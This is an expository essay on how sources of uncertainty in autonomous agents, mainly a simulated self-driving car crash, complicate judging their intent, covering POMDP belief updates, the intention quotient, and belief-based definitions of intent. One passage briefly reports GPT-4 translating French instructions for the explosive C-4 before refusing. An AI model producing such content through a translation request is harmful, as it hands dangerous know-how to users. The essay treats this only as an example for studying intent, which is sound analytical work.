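# Sources of uncertainty in autonomous agents and their effect on judgements of intent

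## What an agent knows and why it matters for judging its aims

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information and chooses actions without anyone approving each choice. Examples include self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, and programs that let a language model run commands on a computer. When an agent does harm, someone has to work out afterwards what it was trying to do. This judge may be an investigator, a court, or sometimes another program. The task is difficult because the agent acted on what it knew at the time, which may differ a good deal from what the judge can see later.

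A self-driving car on a slippery street hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck parked close to a crosswalk. The car's aim is unclear. It may have been heading for the end of the street and been unable to see the pedestrian until it was too late to brake. Its software may give no weight to pedestrians. Or it may have been aiming at the pedestrian, in which case the truck and the slippery road make the collision look like an accident.

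Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, simulated this crash and asked how much a judge could learn about the car's aim from its conduct. They could check the answer because they had programmed the driver themselves. Cano Córdoba explains in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) that the driver was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if the chance arose. The researchers also examined a reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian's position and a cautious one, over the same sequence of events. The three drivers were almost impossible to tell apart from that sequence alone.

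Older AI programs often stored their beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit entries, so a judge could find the intention by reading the code. As Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out, a system that has learned its behaviour from data has no such entries. The judge therefore has to infer its aim from what it does, and needs an exact way to describe what the agent could do and what information it had.

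### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes everything about the world at one moment that the analysis needs. In the simulated street, it consists of the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, how slippery the road is and whether the truck is present. At each step the car can take one of three *actions*: brake, accelerate or coast. The result is partly random. Braking reduces the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second on the dry part of the road, but may not reduce it at all on the slippery part. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its action. In the simplest case, it assigns one fixed action to each state.

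A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts these pieces together. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as four items (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

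Under the Markov property, the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave the reward out of their model, which suits a judge who is trying to determine what the agent was after. Their model of a street has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

In an MDP, chance affects only what happens next. The agent may not know what its braking will achieve, but it always knows exactly where it is, how fast it is going and where the pedestrian is. Kaelbling and colleagues say it has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

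### Observations and beliefs

No real car has those abilities. A car receives *observations*, such as a camera image, a radar return or a message from another vehicle. For a language-model agent, the observations are mostly text, such as file contents or tool output. A *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, adds two items to the four above: a set of possible observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. In the street example, the car is likely to observe "nobody at the kerb" both when nobody is there and when somebody is standing behind the truck.

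The agent therefore needs something better than its latest observation to act on. A policy that maps each observation straight to an action does the same thing in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Their remedy is a *belief state* b, a list that gives each possible state s a probability b(s) in the light of everything observed so far. After each action a and observation o, the agent computes a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

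b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

For each candidate state s′, the sum adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving there. The factor O weights the result by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An example from the same paper illustrates the rule. Four squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and square 3 is the goal. The agent can observe only whether it is on the goal. It can try to move east or west. With probability 0.9 it moves in the direction it chose, and otherwise it moves in the opposite direction. If it runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. At the start it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not observe the goal.

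| Square | Belief at the start | After moving east, before observing | After observing "not the goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The observation rules out square 3, and dividing the remaining entries by their total, 0.667, gives the last column. If the agent moves east again and still finds no goal, the same arithmetic gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent would then be fairly sure that it is on square 4, just past the goal.

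So the agent should turn round and go west. But there is a 26% chance that it is on square 1 or 2, where west is the wrong way. Suppose it is on square 2, next to the goal. Stepping east has a 0.9 chance of reaching the goal, and stepping west has a 0.1 chance. If the agent steps west, a judge who can see the whole row and considers only the state will find that it picked the worst action available and seems to be avoiding the goal. But given its belief state, the agent is pursuing the goal as well as anything could with those observations.

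The update produces belief states that match the true probabilities only if T and O are correct, a condition that Kaelbling and colleagues state explicitly. If T or O is wrong, the formula still produces a belief state with no sign of error, and this can make the agent confident of something false.

### The perfect-knowledge assumption

In this kind of analysis, an agent's *intention* is the set of states it acts to reach. For the crash, the question is whether the agent acted to reach the set of all states in which the car and pedestrian collide. Lawyers and philosophers usually mean something richer by intention, but a judge can calculate with this narrower definition.

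The calculation is easiest under a *perfect-knowledge assumption*, namely that the agent knows the state and the model and has computed the best policy for its purpose. If such an agent intends a collision, no other policy open to it would make one more probable. Cano Córdoba and colleagues turn this into a test in which a judge compares the probability of a collision under the car's policy with the highest probability that any allowed policy could produce. If the two are equal, that is evidence that the car was aiming at the collision, while any shortfall in the car's figure is evidence that it was not.

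Perfect knowledge in this sense does not require knowing the future. A self-driving car on a slippery road still satisfies the assumption if it has the correct probability that its brakes will fail to grip, but not if that probability is wrong.

The test is unreliable when the assumption is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the most dangerous policy would cause a collision with probability 0.90 and the car's own policy causes one with probability 0.89. The strict test clears the car, although a car trying to hit someone could easily fall 0.01 short because its camera was slightly inaccurate. The test can also implicate a car that was trying to avoid the pedestrian. Suppose a faulty camera places the pedestrian two metres to the left of where they are standing, and the car swerves right to go round them. A car aiming at the pedestrian might have done exactly the same.

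### Five sources of uncertainty

Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the assumption implausible for any agent in a complex environment and give five reasons. An agent observes, models, computes and acts in a cycle, and each reason concerns one of the stages before it acts.

| Source of uncertainty | Where it enters | What it could look like in the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Observing | The camera puts the pedestrian a metre from their true position |
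| Partial observability | Observing | The truck hides the pedestrian from even a perfect camera |
| Abstraction | Modelling | The car's map records the truck as an obstacle and has no entry for the space behind it |
| Inaccurate models of other agents | Modelling | The car predicts that pedestrians wait until it has passed |
| Bounded computation | Computing | The planner has a tenth of a second and stops before it finds the best action |

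The five sources of uncertainty all become visible in the agent's actions, although none of them starts at the acting stage. Those actions are often the only evidence for judging its intent. Each source in the table would explain why the car failed to brake, but so would an intention to hit the pedestrian.

The five sources on this list overlap. Sensor error and partial observability, for instance, are both features of the observation function. Sensor error means that one state can produce several different observations, while partial observability means that several states can produce the same one. In practice they occur together. The office robot that Kaelbling and colleagues describe sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction, so a reading of "L-junction" could come from either. Noise that never made two states look alike would do no harm, since the agent could always work out the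 true state.

Abstraction can create partial observability even when an agent's sensors work well. If a car's model rounds every position to the nearest metre, two states that differ by 40 centimetres may become one, and the policy has to treat them alike, as if the camera could not tell them apart. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* illustrates how observability depends on the level of description with the example of a traveller who has just landed in Paris, who knows where they are on a map of cities but may be lost on a map of the airport.

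Limits on computation interact with the other sources of uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that uncertainty about the state probably makes reasoning harder than any other complication does. The POMDP shows why. Even the row of four squares allows infinitely many belief states, because the probabilities can take any values that add up to 1, and an ideal policy needs an action for each. Designers who cannot compute such a policy simplify the model, which adds more abstraction. A judge may therefore be wrong to assume that only one of the five sources explains a crash.

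An agent can also fall short of an aim for reasons other than uncertainty. In the later thesis, Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why an agent might pursue an aim imperfectly: training stopped before the policy was as good as it could get, the model differs from the real environment, or the agent has to trade off several goals. The last does not depend on what the agent knows. A car with perfect sensors and complete information could intend to hit the pedestrian and still pass up the surest way of doing it because it also has to reach the end of the street. It would then fail the strict test for intent.

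### The judge's own limits

A judge studying the car is also taking in information about a world that it sees only in part. All five sources apply again.

The crash log is a set of sensor readings, perhaps from the sensors under suspicion. The judge usually cannot see the agent's belief state, which is the evidence they need most. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat this as an intrinsic limitation of any method based only on policies. An agent intends an outcome only if it acts in the belief that its actions are a good way to bring that outcome about, so a method without access to beliefs can provide only incomplete evidence of intent.

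The judge's model is also an abstraction. In the simulated street, positions are in whole metres and speeds are in whole metres per second, up to 5. Converting a real car's continuous world into a list of states for analysis may lose fine-grained details, as Cano Córdoba acknowledges, and those details might determine how a collision is judged.

In the simulation, a single number sets how readily the pedestrian steps within reach of the car, from 0 for someone who never does to 1 for someone who ignores cars altogether. The researchers set it at 0.5, but a judge would not have this number after a real crash. Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that a judge may treat other people as part of the environment's randomness, since it makes no difference to the car whether the pedestrian moves by plan or by chance. This seems right, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and accurate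 probabilities are hard to get for human behaviour.

In the thesis, each calculation on the simulated street generally took less than a second. But computing exact probabilities takes more computation as the model grows, and a city is much larger than one street. Estimating the probabilities by sampling many simulated runs takes less computation but is less precise.

Investigators have some advantages over the car. They can spend months on a decision it made in a fraction of a second, and they can often run the agent again under changed conditions. But their errors can combine with the agent's. If they use the manufacturer's model of pedestrians and that model is wrong, the car's conduct will look sensible to them for the same reason that the planner selected it. If they build a different model and theirs is the wrong one, a competent car may appear to have caused harm deliberately.

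### Two errors and four grades of fault

A judge can go wrong in two ways: by finding intent that was absent, or by missing intent that was present.

Cano Córdoba gives an example of finding intent where there was none. A car's sign reader confuses the numbers 30 and 80, so the car accelerates to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. Its policy shows evidence of intentional speeding, but its beliefs would show that it was trying to go as fast as the limit allows. The thesis partly defends the finding of intent because the flaw is systematic and, for other road users, functionally equivalent to deliberate speeding. That is a fair description of the danger in the 30 zone, but a less convincing account of the car's intent. If the sign reader mixes up the two numbers in both directions, the car will also drive at 30 where it could do 80, which a car that intended to speed would not do. The car also needs a different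 repair, a new sign reader rather than a new objective.

The simulated crash shows how a judge can miss intent. The driver was trying to hit the pedestrian, but with a truck in the way and a slippery road, any driver could have changed little in the last moments, and an innocent explanation fitted the conduct nearly as well. Stricter standards of evidence reduce false findings of intent but make judges miss real intent more often. Cano Córdoba compares the choice of standard to the one legal systems make when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials but only a preponderance of the evidence in many civil cases.

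Much may hang on the result. Liability rules for autonomous agents have yet to take shape, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it plausible that a manufacturer should answer to a higher standard if its agent harms people intentionally than if the harm is negligent or purely accidental. With recklessness added, there are four grades, and belief states give a rough way of separating them:

- The collision is *intended* if the car acted in order to bring it about.
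- It is *reckless* if the car's belief state gave a collision a substantial probability and the car drove on regardless, for the sake of something else.
- It is *negligent* if the car's belief state gave a collision too little probability, and a carefully built car with the same observations would have recognised the danger and slowed down beside the truck.
- It is *accidental* if even a carefully built car would have driven the same way and hit the pedestrian.

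These are working definitions, and a court would use its own. With a machine, the negligence will usually lie in the design, and so with the people who built it. An intention to harm can still show in conduct. Cano Córdoba expects a driver with that aim to wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, and a reckless or negligent driver to pay no attention to the pedestrian. Recklessness and negligence are harder to tell apart. The thesis puts both in the middle range of its *intention quotient*, a score from 0 to 1 for how close an agent comes to the most effective pursuit of an outcome. By the definitions above, they differ in the probability the car assigned to a collision beforehand, and a score computed from the policy alone does not include that probability.

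## Measuring evidence of intent

The intention quotient relaxes the strict test for an agent with perfect knowledge. Both compare the agent's policy with the other policies it could have followed, and the strict test is easiest to understand with an example small enough to work out by hand.

### The strict test

Let S_I be the set of states in which the event has happened, here a collision. P_π(s) is the probability that an agent following policy π from state s will at some point reach S_I. P_max(s) and P_min(s) are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in the *comparison set* can produce, that is, any policy against which the judge thinks it fair to measure the agent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat the agent's policy as evidence of intent in state s if

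P_π(s) = P_max(s)

and as evidence of non-intent otherwise.

Suppose a car is driving fast on a wet road, two decisions away from a crosswalk where a pedestrian is about to step out. At each decision it can brake or coast. Coasting leaves the speed as it is. Braking at the first decision slows the car with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. The probability of a collision then depends on the car's speed at the second decision and on what it does there:

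| Speed at the second decision | Brake | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Braking twice leads to a collision with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the lowest of any policy. Coasting twice leads to a collision with probability 0.8, the highest of any policy.

Suppose a driver aims at the pedestrian and coasts twice, but a glitch makes it brake at the second decision one time in fifty. Its collision probability is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.792. This is below 0.8, so under the strict test its policy is evidence of non-intent, just like the policy of a driver that brakes twice.

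The opposite error is possible with a misinformed driver. Suppose the driver is trying to avoid the pedestrian, but its engineers swapped the effects of braking and coasting on a wet road. It expects coasting to be the safest action, so it coasts twice. Its collision probability is then exactly 0.8, which counts as evidence of intent under the strict test.

The test also implicates every driver when the choice of policy doesn't affect the probability of a collision. If the car is already sliding and every policy leads to a collision with probability 0.9, every policy reaches the maximum probability.

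In their 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues argue that if an agent with perfect knowledge intends an event, it must maximise the event's probability. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba strengthens this to "if and only if", so that maximising the probability also implies intent. This converse seems wrong even for an agent with perfect knowledge, because a policy can maximise the probability of an event the agent does not care about if that event always accompanies something the agent wants.

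### Intention quotient and scope of agency

The repair uses the same three probabilities. The *scope of agency* is the distance between the best and worst policies for reaching the event:

σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

The *intention quotient* is the agent's position within that range:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) ÷ (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

A third driver on the wet road coasts at the first decision and brakes at the second. It is still going fast when it brakes, so its collision probability is 0.4. At the first decision its scope of agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its intention quotient is (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.33. This means its collision probability is a third of the way from that of the safest policy to that of the most dangerous one.

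The driver with the glitch now scores (0.792 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.99, so a judge would no longer clear it because of a one-in-fifty fault. The sliding car has a scope of agency of 0, so its quotient would be 0 ÷ 0 and the judge correctly gets no verdict. But the misinformed driver scores exactly 1, so the quotient does not fix that failure.

On a realistic street nobody can list the policies by hand. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use probabilistic model checking, a family of programs that compute exact probabilities on a model. To find P_max, such a program assigns 1 to every collision state and works outwards from there. The value of any other state is the highest that a single action can secure, given the values of the states it may lead to:

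P_max(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) P_max(s′)

Replacing the maximum with a minimum in the same calculation gives the lowest probability. The calculation of P_π uses the agent's own action instead of a maximum or minimum, so the judge needs the agent in the form of a policy on the model. If the agent is a neural network, someone first has to translate it into such a policy, at least for the relevant states.

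The result also depends on the comparison set. If the judge includes a policy in which the car never leaves the kerb, and so hits nobody, P_min on the wet road falls from 0.2 to 0. The third driver's quotient then rises from 0.33 to 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, although the driver has not changed. To avoid such comparisons, Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. A judge could also leave out policies that rely on things the car could not see.

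### From one moment to a whole crash

A crash is a sequence of states, which the researchers call a *trace*. They average the scope of agency over all the states in it. For the quotient they use a weighted average, in which each state counts in proportion to its scope of agency:

ρ(trace) = Σ σ(s) ρ(s) ÷ Σ σ(s)

Since σ(s) × ρ(s) equals P_π(s) − P_min(s), this equals the total amount by which the agent raised the event's probability above its minimum, divided by the total amount by which it could have raised it. Moments when the agent could change the probability only slightly have little effect on the result.

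A judge then sets three thresholds. In the case study, if the average scope of agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more is evidence of intent and a quotient of 0.25 or less is evidence of non-intent. Any other result is "not enough evidence". Cano Córdoba describes these values as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that all parties agree on thresholds beforehand.

Suppose the third driver hits the pedestrian. Its trace has three states: the first decision, the second decision at high speed, and the collision.

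| State | P_min | P_π | P_max | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Second decision, fast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Collision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The quotient for the trace is (0.2 + 0) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.2, low enough for evidence of non-intent. But the average scope of agency is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.33, so there is not enough evidence for a verdict. The definition includes the collision state, where no driver could change anything. Without that state, the average would rise to 0.5, which is enough for a finding of non-intent. Including or excluding one state makes little difference on a long trace, but the starting point can matter a good deal, and the method has no rule for choosing it.

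When there is too little evidence, the judge analyses *counterfactual scenarios*, which are traces close to the original. A human expert can propose them by asking, for instance, what would have changed if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. Software can also generate them by varying selected features of the scene within fixed ranges. A third method is to take every trace within a certain distance of the original, using some measure of how similar two states are. This method needs the least expertise, but the distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain.

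In the version in Cano Córdoba's thesis, the car and the pedestrian move as before and only the background changes. The trace still ends in a collision. It must also be possible in the model, meaning some choice of actions could produce it, even if this driver would not have made those choices. The judge adds scenarios in batches until the averages pass the thresholds or the number of scenarios reaches a limit.

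### The simulated crash

The case study uses the street with the truck and the slippery patch. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define a collision by distance, and presumably mean that the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other both along the street and across it. But the formula in both the paper and the thesis joins the two conditions with "or", so a car would count as hitting a pedestrian whenever it drove past one on the other side of the road. Hardly any driver could then avoid a "collision", which does not fit the scope of agency they report. Even with "and", the definition includes some near misses.

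On the original trace, the driver programmed to hit the pedestrian had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of 0.18. Its policy was close to the most dangerous one available, but the most dangerous and the safest policies differed little in risk. The researchers therefore generated new scenarios, five at a time. They moved the start and end of the slippery stretch by up to 10 metres either way, varied how slippery it was and how careful the pedestrian was, and sometimes removed the truck.

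| Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The figures for six or more scenarios are averages over five runs. With 21 scenarios, both numbers passed their thresholds after about five minutes of computing on an ordinary processor. The quotient was already above 0.75 with six scenarios and kept rising, which reduces the concern that the procedure is somewhat suspect because it keeps sampling until it reaches a verdict. The later batches were needed for the scope of agency.

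The researchers then put all three of their drivers through the same procedure.

| Driver | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Reckless, ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intent |

The reckless driver reached the limit of 100 scenarios without a verdict, and its quotient apparently settled around 0.53. More scenarios would probably not have produced one. Cano Córdoba proves in the thesis that an agent's quotient for avoiding an event is always 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, so the cautious driver's 0.14 for a collision is also 0.86 for avoiding one. A driver that is indifferent to collisions has no reason to score near 0 or 1, so the lack of a verdict describes it fairly.

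A single scenario was sometimes enough to separate drivers that had looked the same in the original crash. The most useful scenarios had a shorter, less slippery wet stretch and no truck, which left more for the driver to decide. These scenarios are evidence about the driver's general policy, and only indirectly about the crash itself. The inference from policy to crash would be weak for a person, since people behave differently on different days, but it is stronger for a car with a fixed policy, because the same policy was in control during the crash.

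The results match how the researchers designed the drivers. But they wrote all three drivers and the crash by hand, and Cano Córdoba says that a thorough validation would compare the scores with what human observers think the drivers intended. The researchers also did not design any of the drivers to be mistaken about anything, so the case study does not test the method on an agent like the misinformed driver on the wet road.

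### Why an intending agent falls short

Cano Córdoba gives three reasons for a shortfall, and two of them apply to drivers already described. The driver with the glitch is a mild case of imperfect training. Competing goals probably explain part of the gap between 0.86 and 1 in the simulation, because waiting for a better chance to hit the pedestrian would have delayed the driver.

Imperfect modelling covers two situations. In one, the agent's model has the right states and actions but the wrong probabilities, because its designers estimated them badly or conditions changed after training. In the other, either the agent's model or the judge's is a simplified version of the other. For example, an agent may have learned to drive in a continuous world, while the judge analyses it on a grid of whole metres. Its policy may then be optimal in the world it learned in and look imperfect only on the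 judge's grid.

Cano Córdoba's view is that in all of these cases an agent that intends an event will stay close to the best policy for it, and that the thresholds can therefore allow for a shortfall "irrespective of the uncertainty's origin". For small errors this can be made exact. Suppose an agent wants a collision and nothing else, and picks the policy that looks best on its own estimates. Suppose also that its estimate of each policy's collision probability is wrong by at most ε. The true probability for the policy it picks is at most ε below the estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the policy that really is best, which is itself at most ε below P_max. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε, and

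ρ ≥ 1 − 2ε ÷ σ

With a scope of agency of 0.6, the quotient cannot drop below 0.75 if ε is at most 0.075. With a scope of agency of 0.18, the average in the original crash, the same guarantee requires ε to be at most 0.0225. By the same argument, an agent whose only aim is to avoid a collision has a quotient of at most 2ε ÷ σ. So if the agent has one aim and its errors are small compared with its scope of agency, the thresholds separate drivers that aim at the pedestrian from drivers that try to avoid hitting one.

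### The same score for opposite aims

The misinformed driver's errors are not small. It puts the collision probability for coasting twice at 0.2 when it is 0.8, so it is off by 0.6. With errors of that size the quotient can come out the wrong way round. Here are four drivers on the wet road, two with a correct model and two whose model has braking and coasting reversed:

| Aim | Correct model | Reversed model |
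|---|---|---|
| Hit the pedestrian | Coasts twice, quotient 1 | Brakes twice, quotient 0 |
| Avoid the pedestrian | Brakes twice, quotient 0 | Coasts twice, quotient 1 |

The main weakness of the method is that no choice of thresholds can sort these drivers by aim, because drivers with opposite aims have identical policies and so identical scores. A threshold sets how far an agent may depart from the best policy before the judge stops attributing intent to it. It does not reflect why an agent departed from that policy or matched it.

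Extra scenarios help if they vary the conditions the error depends on. For example, if only the wet-road entries are reversed, the driver that wants to avoid the pedestrian will brake on a dry road, and its quotient will fall. But if the error applies in every scenario the judge tries, more scenarios only make a wrong verdict look better supported. To separate the two cases, investigators have to correct one suspected defect at a time and see whether the conduct changes.

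The method does not model belief, but the thesis refers to it at one point, in defining commitment. Under that definition, an agent is committed to an event if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high whenever the event is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. Cano Córdoba explains those two conditions as the agent believing that the goal is still achievable and not yet achieved. But the conditions use P_max and P_min, which come from the judge's model, and a misinformed agent's own estimates could be very different.

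### Definitions that include belief

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) include the agent's beliefs in the definition of intention itself. They define intention relative to an *epistemic state*, which consists of the probabilities the agent gives to different causal models and a utility function that measures how much it values each outcome. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. Roughly, the intended outcomes are the smallest set such that the agent's best policy would change if it could not obtain them.

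Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have been at least as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 3. Burning the garage gains him 7, and leaving it alone gains him 0. If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10, which is better than 7, so he intends to get the payout. If the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0, which is worse than 7, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows it will burn.

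In symbols, an agent following π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

Here E[U] is expected utility. Y must also be minimal, meaning that removing any outcome from it breaks the inequality. This excludes side effects that merely accompany the real reasons. For the same purpose, the full definition fixes an outcome only in circumstances where the agent's choice affects it.

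All of these quantities come from the agent's *subjective causal model*, its own picture of what depends on what. In an example Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because in his own model they are two different people.

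The same reasoning distinguishes the two drivers that coast twice. The driver with a correct model coasts because coasting makes a collision likely. If the collisions that coasting produces were guaranteed whatever it did, braking would serve it just as well, so it intends to hit the pedestrian. The driver with the reversed model intends to miss the pedestrian, because it coasts in the expectation that coasting will avoid a collision.

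Ward and colleagues also argue that the definition they started from, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, lets an agent intend outcomes it cannot cause. In their example, a program recommends videos and earns reward while the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest reward. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program therefore intends the user to "watch" only in the case where the user is asleep, even though it cannot cause anyone to fall asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that their own definition rules this out, because if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision must be an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model.

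Any such definition is difficult to apply because a judge has to find out what the agent's subjective model is. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version that a judge can apply from outside. The judge changes the environment so that the outcome is guaranteed and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course.

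They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under every change a judge could make to the environment. It must also change its policy only when this makes it strictly better off. The first condition brings back the perfect-knowledge assumption in a more demanding form, because the agent must choose perfectly in altered worlds as well as in the actual one. A driver with a reversed model does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the behavioural test will agree with the belief-based definition for the agents that most need that definition.

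The test can also give misleading results for language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the researchers added to the request that the user already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence made the text's subject clear. The sentence was meant to fix the outcome that the user knows how to make C-4, but it also changed the information available to the model.

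*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition and describes it as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits the test an outside judge runs better than it fits the definition, which depends on the agent's beliefs and which the test only approximates. The paper then assesses intent at the level of design, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm is built the way it is. This avoids having to determine an agent's beliefs, but it assesses the designers' intent instead of the agent's. Engineers who reversed two entries by mistake did not intend to cause collisions, so on this approach their car would not intend to cause them either.

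### Foresight and side effects

Lawyers have long argued about how far intent depends on what a person foresaw. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on English and American criminal law, where the test of foresight for intent is subjective and depends on what the accused expected. In 1960 the House of Lords held in *DPP v Smith* that people intend whatever a reasonable person would judge to be the natural consequences of their actions. English law soon abandoned this objective test because it brought intent too close to gross negligence and so blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. An intention quotient computed on the judge's model is closer to the objective test than to the current subjective one.

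An agent can intend an event that is unlikely to happen. An assassin who hits a target from so far away that a hit was improbable still intended to hit it. Otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. The assassin's intention quotient may be close to 1, since no other action available from there would be more dangerous. But if the best possible shot has a 2% chance of hitting, the scope of agency is about 0.02 and the judge has too little evidence for a verdict.

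An agent can also intend an impossible event. Someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft without knowing that the police sold them a dud intends the explosion, because they gave it a probability above zero. On an accurate model, no policy could have made that device explode, so the scope of agency is 0.

The definitions differ most on side effects. Suppose the bomber wants only the insurance money for the aircraft. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the passengers' deaths are unintended, like the destruction of Alice's car, because guaranteeing them would not make any other action just as good for the bomber. English law has a second category, *oblique intent*, for side effects that the accused knew to be virtually certain, and it can be enough for murder. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if the agent regards it as almost certain, either from the action itself or once the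 intended result occurs. The deaths are therefore obliquely intended even if the bomb will probably fail, because the passengers will die if it explodes.

Applying the three approaches to these cases and to the misinformed driver gives quite different answers:

| Event | Intention quotient | Ward and colleagues | Ashton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-range shot hits | No verdict, agency too low | Intended | Directly intended |
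| Passengers die from a working bomb planted for the insurance | Evidence of intent | Unintended | Obliquely intended |
| Passengers would have died, but the bomb was a dud | No verdict, agency 0 | Unintended | Obliquely intended |
| The misinformed driver hits the pedestrian it tried to avoid | Evidence of intent at the first decision | Unintended | Unintended |

The quotient has the same value for an aim and for a side effect that always accompanies it. A policy that maximises the chance of the payout also maximises the chance that the passengers die, so a judge who knows only the policy cannot tell which the bomber wanted. This may not matter much if the law treats both alike, but it matters to an engineer who has to find the fault, because an agent that aims to cause deaths needs a different repair from one that gives them no weight.

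Ashton's definition of direct intent is very broad. Besides an explicit aim, he accepts an *implicit aim*, which exists if the agent knew of an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. This corresponds to any quotient above 0, as long as the probabilities are the agent's own. The driver that coasts first and brakes second would qualify if it had a correct model, since it would have known that braking twice was safer. So would nearly every driver on every journey, because there is always some safer way to drive. Ashton says that the condition reflects how courts infer intent from conduct, and concedes that a car built to obey it might never leave the garage. Neither his definition nor the quotient combines the agent's own probabilities with a threshold above zero, as a workable rule must.

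He also sees an advantage in judging machines, because an algorithm's estimate of what an action would lead to may be on record, while a human defendant's expectations can't be observed directly. This applies only to agents that make such estimates. A *model-free* learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without building a model of what its actions cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a definition by the legal philosopher Duff to these agents. By that definition, people act with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The reward can plausibly stand in for wanting. The nearest equivalent to belief is that training made the action more probable because it tended to produce the result, though the paper raises the possibility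 that this stretches the word too far. If a self-driving car controlled by such an agent hits someone, investigators may find no estimate of a collision in its software and will have to rely on its training and conduct.

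## Sensor error

A sensor error is a wrong reading of something that the agent does measure. Facts that no sensor measures come under partial observability.

If the designers know how often a sensor errs and under what conditions, they can build those errors into the observation function O, and the agent's belief state will account for them. The errors that mislead an agent are mostly ones that O leaves out or underestimates.

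### Four kinds of error

Errors differ in what becomes of them as the agent takes more readings, and this affects how its conduct looks from outside.

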